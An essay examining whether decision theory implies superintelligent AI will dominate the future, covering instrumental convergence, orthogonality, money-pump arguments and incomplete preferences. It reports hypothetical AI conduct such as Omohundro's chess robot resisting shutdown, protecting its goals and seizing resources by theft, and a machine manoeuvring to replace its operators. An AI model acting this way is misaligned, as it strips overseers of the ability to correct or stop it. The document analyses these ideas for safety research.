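# Does rational decision-making imply that superintelligent agents will control the long-run future?

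## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. On the standard account, which mathematicians and economists developed in the mid-twentieth century, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. This is roughly the option whose possible outcomes are best on average, judged by the agent's own preferences. Since the 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have used this account to predict the future. They argue that if it correctly describes rationality, artificial agents that make far better decisions than people will gain lasting control over most of what happens and most resources, an outcome called long-run dominance for short.

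The case for it is scattered over several decades of writing. Put together, it comes to six premises.

1. Capable agents avoid dominated strategies (plans that are worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another plan it could have followed), so they will be expected-utility maximisers.
2. Such agents have goals about the world.
3. For most such goals it is rational to seek power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and to go on seeking it up to the point of control.
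4. Agents that decide better gain ground over time on agents that decide worse.
5. Agents far better than people at deciding will exist and will be able to take control.
6. Control of that kind lasts.

Premises 1 to 3 give a rational agent a reason to want control. Premise 4 adds a separate argument, that selection can lead to control even if nobody wants it. For example, a shipping company that leaves its pricing to better software may end up with its rivals' routes even if the software has no goals that concern shipping. Both arguments also need premises 5 and 6, because an agent can want control and fail to get it, and a lead that others can later reverse does not determine who controls the long-run future.

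Doubts about premise 5 or 6 weaken both routes to the conclusion, while doubts about any other premise weaken only one. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true and treats them all as independent. The motive route, which uses five premises, then has about a 33% chance of holding, and the selection route, which uses three, has about a 51% chance. The chance that at least one route holds is about 58%. Greater confidence in premises 1 to 4 could not raise this above 64%, the chance that superior agents can both take control and keep it. These figures are only illustrative, since the premises are surely positively correlated.

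Expected utility theory alone also implies nothing about who will control the long-run future. *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introductory guide, separates normative decision theory, which concerns what an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would choose, from descriptive decision theory, which concerns what real agents such as people do. Expected utility theory is normative, and psychologists have found that people depart from it in regular ways. Predicting that superintelligent agents will be in control therefore requires a further factual claim, that future machines will come close to the ideal.

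### Preference, utility and expected utility

An agent prefers oranges to apples if it chooses an orange whenever it could have either. A utility function represents such preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for what the agent likes better. For example, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, assigns a utility of 0.5 to a plum, 1 to an apple and 2 to an orange.

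Now let the agent hold one apple, and let someone offer to take it in exchange for a coin toss that pays an orange on heads and a plum on tails. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(toss) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25

Keeping the apple is worth 1, so an expected-utility maximiser accepts the gamble, although half the time it will end up worse off, with a plum. If the coin lands heads only three times in ten, the gamble's expected utility falls to 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the same agent refuses even though its tastes have not changed.

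Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, changes none of the agent's choices. The theory doesn't favour any particular tastes, so an agent that valued plums above everything else could maximise expected utility just as well. An agent can also maximise expected utility without having any such numbers in mind. The essay gives the example of a hospital administrator, Robert, who saves as many lives as a fixed budget allows. Except for purchases too big for the budget, his spending will look as if he had put one consistent price on a life, perhaps $500,000, even if he would find it shameful to think of a figure.

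Inconsistent trading can leave an agent worse off, which the same essay illustrates with a trader called Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. Alice swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and one orange. If she had made no trades, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges, so she has followed a dominated strategy as long as apples are worth something to her. Premise 1 generalises from cases like this. Bales sets out the reasoning in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*: unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that ends in a sure loss; sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable in this way; so they will behave as if they maximise expected utility. The first step relies on mathematical results known as coherence theorems,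 and whether they support it is disputed.

### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), gives the example of a system whose final goal is to prove theorems. Money would be useful to it for hiring research assistants or renting computers, but it would not want money for its own sake. Premise 3 is a strong form of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power.

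In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This is his answer to the objection that a really intelligent being would want something better. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

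The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether full rationality requires more. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday until the day comes. Parfit thought this indifference was irrational, but Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that such a man could still plan extremely well.

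Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that skill at planning is not the kind of intelligence that would make a machine dangerous. According to Bales and colleagues, they think a threat to humanity would require an intelligence that can reflect on its own goals, and that a system with this ability would move towards ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. The reviewers reply that many people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting in this way. This is a fair reply to the claim that general intelligence always leads agents to reform their goals, but it doesn't show what a much greater capacity for reflection would do. The review draws a different objection from Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, that designers, training methods and technical limits will narrow the goals of real systems, so what holds across all possible goals may be irrelevant.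 Bostrom's thesis survives this objection because he says it concerns what is logically possible, not what is easy to build, but for the same reason it provides no probabilities.

The conclusion could hold without the orthogonality thesis, which is not one of the six premises, because superintelligences might end up in control even if they all turned out to be kind. But the thesis does bear on premise 3. Bostrom lists renouncing material acquisitiveness among the traits people associate with wisdom. If intelligence reliably brought that trait, theorists could not predict that very intelligent agents would want resources.

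Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, cites Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. That definition doesn't mention goals, but the six premises concern superintelligent agents, which greatly exceed the best humans in almost every kind of thinking and also act in pursuit of goals. Some researchers think the argument relies heavily on this addition without justifying it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that the usual picture of a rational, utility-directed machine mind is an abstraction first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. He argues that people could have very advanced AI without building agents of that type.

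### How the argument developed

The fear that machines will rule over people is older than computers. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" because people were giving them more power every day. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and at some stage "to take control".

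The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, proposed a mechanism. Good (1962) imagined a series of machines, starting with one that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The next, built at greater cost, would have that of a baby, and the third that of a baby Newton, which people could educate and ask to design its own successor. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) generalized the idea. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make. He also thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000, but none was.

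That famous line was conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit the condition when they quote Good, as Yudkowsky (2013) does in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where the quotation ends just before it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge includes the condition in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, but rejects the hope behind it because he thinks such a machine would not be humankind's tool. The disagreement is about premise 5, that superior machines would exist and could take control from people who wished to keep it. Good had argued for the first half, but the second needs its own argument. He sketched one in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. Good wrote that readiness to switch off the power may not be enough, because the machine could recommend who its operators should be, see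 that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

The selection route also dates from these years. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would come to dominate the world, so the others would have to hand their own government to machines or submit to countries that had already done so. The machines need no ambition for this to happen, because rivalry between states leads governments to give up control knowingly. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote more briefly in 1988 that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. Neither passage, as Muehlhauser presents it, contains a model of how fast the better decision-maker gains or what the worse one can do about it.

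The motive route in its present form comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who presented it in a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he takes the most harmless goal he can think of, winning at chess, and argues that a robot with this goal will resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games. It will try to improve itself, because better algorithms would permanently improve its results. It will protect its goals, because changing them would make its whole future worse by its present standards. It will also acquire more space, time, energy and matter, by theft if necessary, because they help with nearly everything. Omohundro says the robot will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its builders are very careful.

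Omohundro also tried to explain why agents would become rational, and not only why they should. Competitors have an incentive to exploit an agent's inconsistencies to take its money, and natural selection does something similar to animals, but both forces act only on weaknesses that a rival is currently exploiting. He argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove it, "if it is not too expensive". That is a big qualification because, as Bostrom pointed out four years later, an agent that never expects to meet a cunning bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs and may save effort by leaving them alone.

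Bostrom is probably the best-known defender of premise 3, but he gives premise 1 only lukewarm support. His argument doesn't depend on premise 1 because it starts with an agent that already has a final goal and is good at finding means to it. From this he derives five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word for these, "drives", because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons, yet nobody says they have a drive to do so.

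Bostrom draws his strongest conclusions about a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals, which could set policy for the whole world. He argues that, for a very wide range of final goals, it would have reason to send self-copying probes across the reachable universe, since gaining further resources after the first successful launch would require almost nothing more from it. He is much less sure about the case of several powerful agents. Strategic considerations complicate it "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend", and an agent that starts late may find no resources left. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined this account of motive with an account of growth, in which the speed of AI progress depends on how much skilled effort goes into it and how difficult the problem is.

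Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended most of the motive route. He treats the growth question behind premise 5 as one about returns on investment, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He compares this return to the multiplication factor *k* of a nuclear pile, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below one, each improvement yields less than the last and progress dies out. A value slightly above one would mean faster but gradual growth across the whole economy, and a value well above one would mean that the first machine to improve itself this way soon far surpasses everyone else. Yudkowsky leans towards the last possibility but presents the question as open.

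More recent defenders rely less on theorems about choice. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) supports premise 2 by arguing that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A small example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. *The Problem* also defends premise 3, by arguing that power and resources help with most goals, and the first half of premise 5, by arguing that AI progress will not stop at the human level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, covers only the growth part and envisages AI producing a century of technological progress in a few years.

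Philosophers have criticized every premise of the motive route. Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* denies that the theorems behind premise 1 exist. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, but no guarantee that advanced systems will have either. Bales and colleagues cite J. Dmitri Gallow, who finds that only some of the supposedly convergent means are convergent, and David Thorstad, who doubts the account of growth behind premise 5. They consider all these debates unresolved.

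AI researchers disagree about whether intelligent systems grow more rational. *Let’s talk about “Convergent Rationality”*, a 2019 essay by a machine-learning researcher, describes people at MIRI as firmly believing that they do and many machine-learning researchers as regarding the idea as confused. The author leans towards the doubters. A program trained to classify images could in principle score better by tampering with the test, but such programs do not seem to do this, however accurate they become. One argument for the idea is that more rational agents would do better under evolutionary pressure, but the author finds it fairly weak because people have done so well despite being so irrational.

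Premise 6 has had the least attention in this literature. Cade expected a seemingly permanent world dictatorship but gave no reason why it should endure. Bostrom, however, notes in a footnote that even an agent without rivals might be unsure of its own stability and hold back from developing technologies that would make rebellion easier.

### Control and catastrophe

Long-run dominance could be shared among many agents, though readers often take the conclusion to require a single ruler. Yudkowsky writes of smarter-than-human "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups. A world that several thousand artificial agents divided among themselves by treaty would fit the description as well as a world ruled by one.

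The rulers also need not be hostile or indifferent to people, because the reasons in premise 3 apply to good goals too. A machine whose only goal was human welfare could do more to achieve it with more energy, more computers and fewer people able to switch it off. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, focused on indifference. It dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and warned that people need scarce resources to live, while machines may have other uses for those resources.

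The six premises therefore don't settle whether people will fare badly, and writers who agree about dominance disagree sharply about this. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that whether a machine's rise to great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, and Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says that possible designs include nice AIs as well as paperclip makers. MIRI now puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in. Its estimate relies on additional premises about how developers build AI, chiefly that current training methods cannot reliably give a system the goals its makers intend. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also claims that the machines would probably create nothing else of value in our place, which the six premises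 don't imply either.

Rejecting the six premises would not show that people are safe. The 2019 essay on convergent rationality describes a hypothetical AI that is very well adapted to conditions on Earth and spreads until it has wiped people out, without modelling the world, planning, or making anything a decision theorist would call a choice.

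## Whether avoiding self-defeating choices requires maximising expected utility

Premise 1 combines two claims. The first is that capable agents avoid dominated strategies, and most people would accept this at least roughly. The second is that only expected-utility maximisers can avoid them, which its defenders usually present as a mathematical result. The mathematics began in the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which patterns of preference amount to maximising expected utility.

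### The four axioms

Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. In the usual notation, X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y, X ~ Y means that it is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y means that one or the other holds. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem uses four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

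- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two lotteries, even if only as equals.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers an orange to an apple also prefers a 30% chance of an orange to a 30% chance of an apple, provided the other 70% is the same in both cases.
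- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. Someone who prefers a dollar to a cent, and a cent to death, would give up a certain cent for a dollar that came with a small enough risk of death.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

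X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

where EU(X) is the expected utility of X, calculated with u. The result runs in both directions, so no utility function can represent an agent that breaks even one axiom.

However, the theorem is not about trades or losses, so we need a further argument to show that breaking the axioms is self-defeating. The usual argument uses a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts because of its preferences but that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all.

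### Circular preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 whose dean can offer her three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because a step up in rank seems worth $500 to her, but she prefers C to A because it pays $1,000 more. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B to A. She then has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

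The dean's scheme only works if she considers each offer in isolation. Suppose she knows in advance that there will be three offers and reasons backwards from the last. If she held B at that point, she would pay to move to A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 less, while refusing it would leave her with C, which she prefers. So she accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid $20 for a contract she likes better than her original one.

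Gustafsson repairs the argument by moving the payment to the start. The academic again holds A and knows every offer in advance. First the dean offers to end the talks at once if she pays $20 to keep A. If she refuses, he offers her B for free, and if she refuses that, he offers her C for free. She would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. So at the second offer she is in effect choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first she is choosing between B and A less $20, and she pays as long as she prefers A to B by more than $20. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she knows she would accept the last one. A longer version of the scheme costs the agent more than $1,000,000.

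The repaired pump needs an assumption that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. It says that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open, not on those the agent has already passed up. Without this assumption, the academic might refuse C at the end because she had earlier turned down B, which she prefers to C. She would then keep A and lose nothing, even though she prefers C to A. An agent with circular preferences can escape this pump only by acting against one of those preferences.

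### Yudkowsky's argument from exploitability

Yudkowsky extends this reasoning from circular preferences to the rest of expected utility theory. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he takes several of the theory's requirements and, for each one, constructs a case in which an agent that violates it takes a loss. Suppose someone thinks that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails, and is offered a trade in which they give up one apple and receive 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. They value what they would receive at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept the trade and lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

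A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In an example adapted from Yudkowsky, a gambler thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, a 70% chance that the match will stop if it rains, and a 20% chance that it will rain and the match will stop. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. A bookmaker sells the gambler ten tickets at 60 cents each that pay $1 if it rains. The bookmaker also sells the gambler ten tickets at 70 cents each that pay $1 if rain stops the match and are refunded if the day is dry. Finally, the bookmaker buys from the gambler, at 20 cents each, ten tickets that pay $1 if it rains and the match stops. The gambler thinks all these prices are fair, but loses $4 if the day is dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match stops.

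The case against breaking independence uses a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning halved, so no utility function fits both choices. Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings, A for the certain million and B for the 90% gamble. A coin toss will decide whether the player gets the prize on the switch or nothing. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands in the player's favour, the choice is then between a certain million and the 90% gamble, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back.

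Foresight blocks this scheme as it blocked the dean's original one. A player who knows they will pay to move the switch back has no reason to pay to move it at all. Specialists still disagree about whether a better money pump exists. Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, one argument for independence needs only minimal assumptions, but arguments for versions of the axiom strong enough for the theorem need notably stronger assumptions. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from March 2026, defends the view that agents can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable, and cites several well-known alternatives to expected utility theory that drop it. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (Elga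 and Gustafsson, 2026), from the same month, argues that under very general conditions a money pump also exists for any agent that cares whether it knows the odds of a bet.

Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on any one of these cases. He sees them as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and says that no rival theory has so many results supporting it. He allows that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but adds that a much more intelligent machine might still look consistent to people because they would be too slow to catch its mistakes. He admits in a footnote that his demonstrations are only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For a real proof he refers readers to the professional literature, particularly the complete class theorem.

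### What the theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through that literature in *There are no coherence theorems*. He was looking for a theorem saying that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless some utility function represents it as maximising expected utility. He reported that none of the results people cite says this:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, assumes the four axioms, and concludes that the agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser.
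- Savage's theorem assumes a different list of axioms about preferences, and derives the agent's probabilities from them as well as its utilities.
- Dutch book results assume an agent that bets according to its degrees of belief, and conclude that a bookmaker can guarantee it a loss if those beliefs break the laws of probability.
- The complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, and concludes that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that rules nothing out.

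The first two results don't concern losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, and an agent with flawless beliefs can have any preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs, but it assumes two of the four axioms that the argument was supposed to establish.

Several readers objected that these are coherence theorems, whatever Thornley calls them. He replied that people may use the phrase as they like, but that on any definition, either no coherence theorems exist or they don't prove what premise 1 requires. Others said he was attacking a straw man, since nobody believes that a powerful AI must be perfectly consistent in every trivial matter. But Thornley was denying a weaker claim, that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

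Thornley is right about the theorems, but it is still true that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must either maximise expected utility or follow a dominated strategy in some cases. The dispute is therefore mainly about completeness. As Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if it were not required, most of the rest of the case for maximising expected utility would fail too.

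### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to do something when it faces two options, because it may choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollars will strictly prefer either one as soon as it contains an extra dollar. The same person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

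Such a gap seems to make an agent exploitable. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It starts with A+. Someone offers B in exchange, and since the agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may accept. The same person then offers A for B, and it may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, so it has followed a dominated strategy even though it never traded for something it liked less than what it gave up.

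Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it swapped A+ for B. Since A is worse than A+, it must now refuse A and keep B. The agent didn't prefer A to B, so refusing A doesn't go against its preferences, whereas the academic had to act against a preference to escape her dean.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces such an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent earlier turned down X, the rule now bars Y because Y is worse than X, and only Z is left. The rule would force the agent to act against its preferences if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to both, and an agent that looked ahead would never have given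 up X for a choice between two worse options.

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, had suggested a simpler policy: trade only for things one strictly prefers. This prevents the loss just described, but it also misses gains. An agent that starts with the plain egg would refuse to swap it for the album, so it could never trade the album for the egg plus a dollar later. Thornley's rule lets the agent make both trades.

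### Gustafsson's precaution pump

Gustafsson accepts that the trades from A+ to B to A don't force the agent to end up worse off, since it could refuse the second one. He argues that a different series of offers does. In this series, the agent holds the egg, and the extra dollars are small enough that adding them still leaves it with no preference between the egg and the album.

1. It can pay $1, keep the egg and stop.
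2. If it refuses, it can pay $2, keep the egg and stop.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the egg for the album at no charge and stop.
4. If it refuses that too, it can keep the egg for free or pay $1 to swap it for the album.

At the fourth offer, either choice seems permissible. If the agent continues past the third offer, it therefore risks ending up with the album less $1 and cannot get anything it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent takes the album at the third offer. Its choice at the second offer is therefore between the egg less $2 and the album, and again either is permissible. If it continues past the first offer, it risks ending up with the egg less $2 and, given what it would choose later, would not get anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So it pays the dollar at the first offer, although it could have kept the egg for free.

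An agent that follows Thornley's rule can safely refuse the first offer. It won't take the egg less $2 after turning down the egg less $1, and if it turns down the free album, it won't pay for the album later. It ends up with the egg or the album and has paid nothing. Gustafsson would call this a mistake, because an option that is no longer available is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what the agent does now. Whether he is right matters less for premise 1 than for the theory of rationality, because he wants to show that rational agents must have complete preferences, while premise 1 is a prediction about what capable machines will be like. A machine that avoids losing money by remembering what it has turned down is no less capable, even if its reasons are flawed.

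Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no grounds to object. Under Thornley's rule, the agent does have grounds. Yudkowsky's other point is harder to dismiss. He noted that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, since a rock has no preferences, and asked for an example of something that powerfully steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and still doesn't fit the theory. Other critics made the same demand. One reader of Thornley's essay offered three hypothetical examples: a system for which working out preferences over everything would take too many resources, one that copies the incomplete values of people, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. People themselves are powerful agents with gaps in their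 preferences, but they also follow dominated strategies fairly often. Nobody has a clean example of what Yudkowsky asked for, but this is only weak evidence for his view, because nobody has a clean example of a powerful agent with complete preferences either.

### Pressure to fill the gaps

Wentworth once thought that a market could avoid self-defeating choices without maximising expected utility. A market of traders who each maximise utility passes up no guaranteed gains, yet the market as a whole has incomplete preferences. He later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them.

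They imagine that two friends, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. The three toppings that matter have these utilities:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on 50 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they keep both vetoes, they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy, for a total utility of 150 to John and 200 to David. If they sign a contract giving up both vetoes, they eat 50 anchovy and 50 pepperoni, and the totals rise to 200 and 250. As a pair, they now have a complete ordering, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy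 above mushroom.

The contract is less attractive if the two kinds of evening aren't equally common. With 20 mushroom evenings and 80 anchovy evenings, giving up both vetoes would reduce David's total from 260 to 220. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. If David gives up his veto with only 25% probability, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays at 80, and the only expected change is that 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. John's expected total then rises from 120 to 140 and David's from 260 to 280. They argue that such a lottery works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Such a system can do better by its original preferences if it commits to more complete ones.

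Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David must agree about which offers are likely. They must also be far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade, which is odd unless a designer or a training process sets up the contract for them. Wentworth and Lorell also note that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser. If the argument is right, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. Few people seem to have done so, which suggests that the contracts are costly to arrange, and an AI made up of competing parts might have similar difficulty arranging them.

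The argument also depends on starting from a weak policy. John and David miss gains because they swap pizzas only when both strictly prefer the new one. Completing their preferences improves on that policy, but a better trading rule might improve on it as much while leaving their preferences incomplete. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, sets out to prove that such a rule exists.

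Petersen's agent chooses between whole plans. At each point, it considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and picks any that it did not rank below another of them at an earlier choice. Petersen proves that an agent that looks ahead and follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result covers choices with uncertain as well as known outcomes, and the rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. If the proofs are sound, incomplete preferences don't commit an agent to dominated strategies, contrary to Wentworth and Lorell's claim.

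A further worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, is that an agent that must stay consistent with its past choices might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. An agent that has swapped the egg and dollar for the album, and then refuses the egg, looks as if it prefers albums. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off for the water. For agents that meet choices they had not foreseen, Petersen proves that some loss of freedom is possible but limited. If the options are sorted into groups so that the agent can compare any two within a group but none across groups, its choice will always stay arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups.

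A critic answered that this only makes the agent complete its preferences earlier. The agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Its actual behaviour matters more than the alternatives it could have chosen if we want to know whether a machine will resist being switched off. This matters for Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. The critic has a good point about behaviour after the start. But before choosing, the agent had no single utility function from which an observer could have predicted the plan, and another copy might have chosen a different one.

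How agents with gaps should treat gambles is also unsettled. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether a box holds the egg or the album, and that a second box always holds the other item plus a dollar. The second box offers the same chances of slightly better things, which seems a reason to prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, the agent does not prefer what is in the second box to what is in the first. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must prefer the second box. If that is right, even agents with large gaps have less freedom than they appear to have.

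### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

All of this concerns what an agent could lose if someone set out to exploit it. Bales thinks that developers, competition and AI systems themselves probably would not remove every exploitable weakness.

Bales begins with continuity, and nobody has a money pump against agents that violate it. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. The agent gets a little safety each time, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Bales gives the example of an AI that considers the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad. It would behave in this way, and it isn't obvious that anyone could easily profit from it. He is more sympathetic to the exploitability argument for completeness. Unlike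 Thornley, he suspects that it succeeds if the aim is only to model how a system behaves.

Successful organisations often have exploitable preferences. Suppose that one company director ranks three plans Z, X, Y, another ranks them X, Y, Z, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the same kind of cycle as the academic's. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite ruthless competition between companies, presumably because nobody exploits these cycles to take their money or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk. There is also some evidence that people break the axioms more often than many other animals do, possibly because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

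Bales then weighs the benefits of immunity against its drawbacks. As Bostrom had noted, a weakness that nobody exploits does no harm. To exploit an AI in this way, someone would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods it cares about. An AI with flawless preferences could still fall victim to fraud, threats or a trader who understood the stock market better. Developers could instead use the effort they spend on removing inconsistencies to make the system better at finance, for example. Exact maximisation is also computationally intractable for any agent that describes the world in much detail.

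An agent with inconsistent preferences may not want to make them consistent. If an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any consistent successor it builds must lack one of these preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, and its builder will regard that as paying to make things worse, because the builder prefers C to A. This weakens Omohundro's argument that self-improving machines would remove their own inconsistencies, but doesn't refute it, because the builder also loses money if it keeps its inconsistent preferences.

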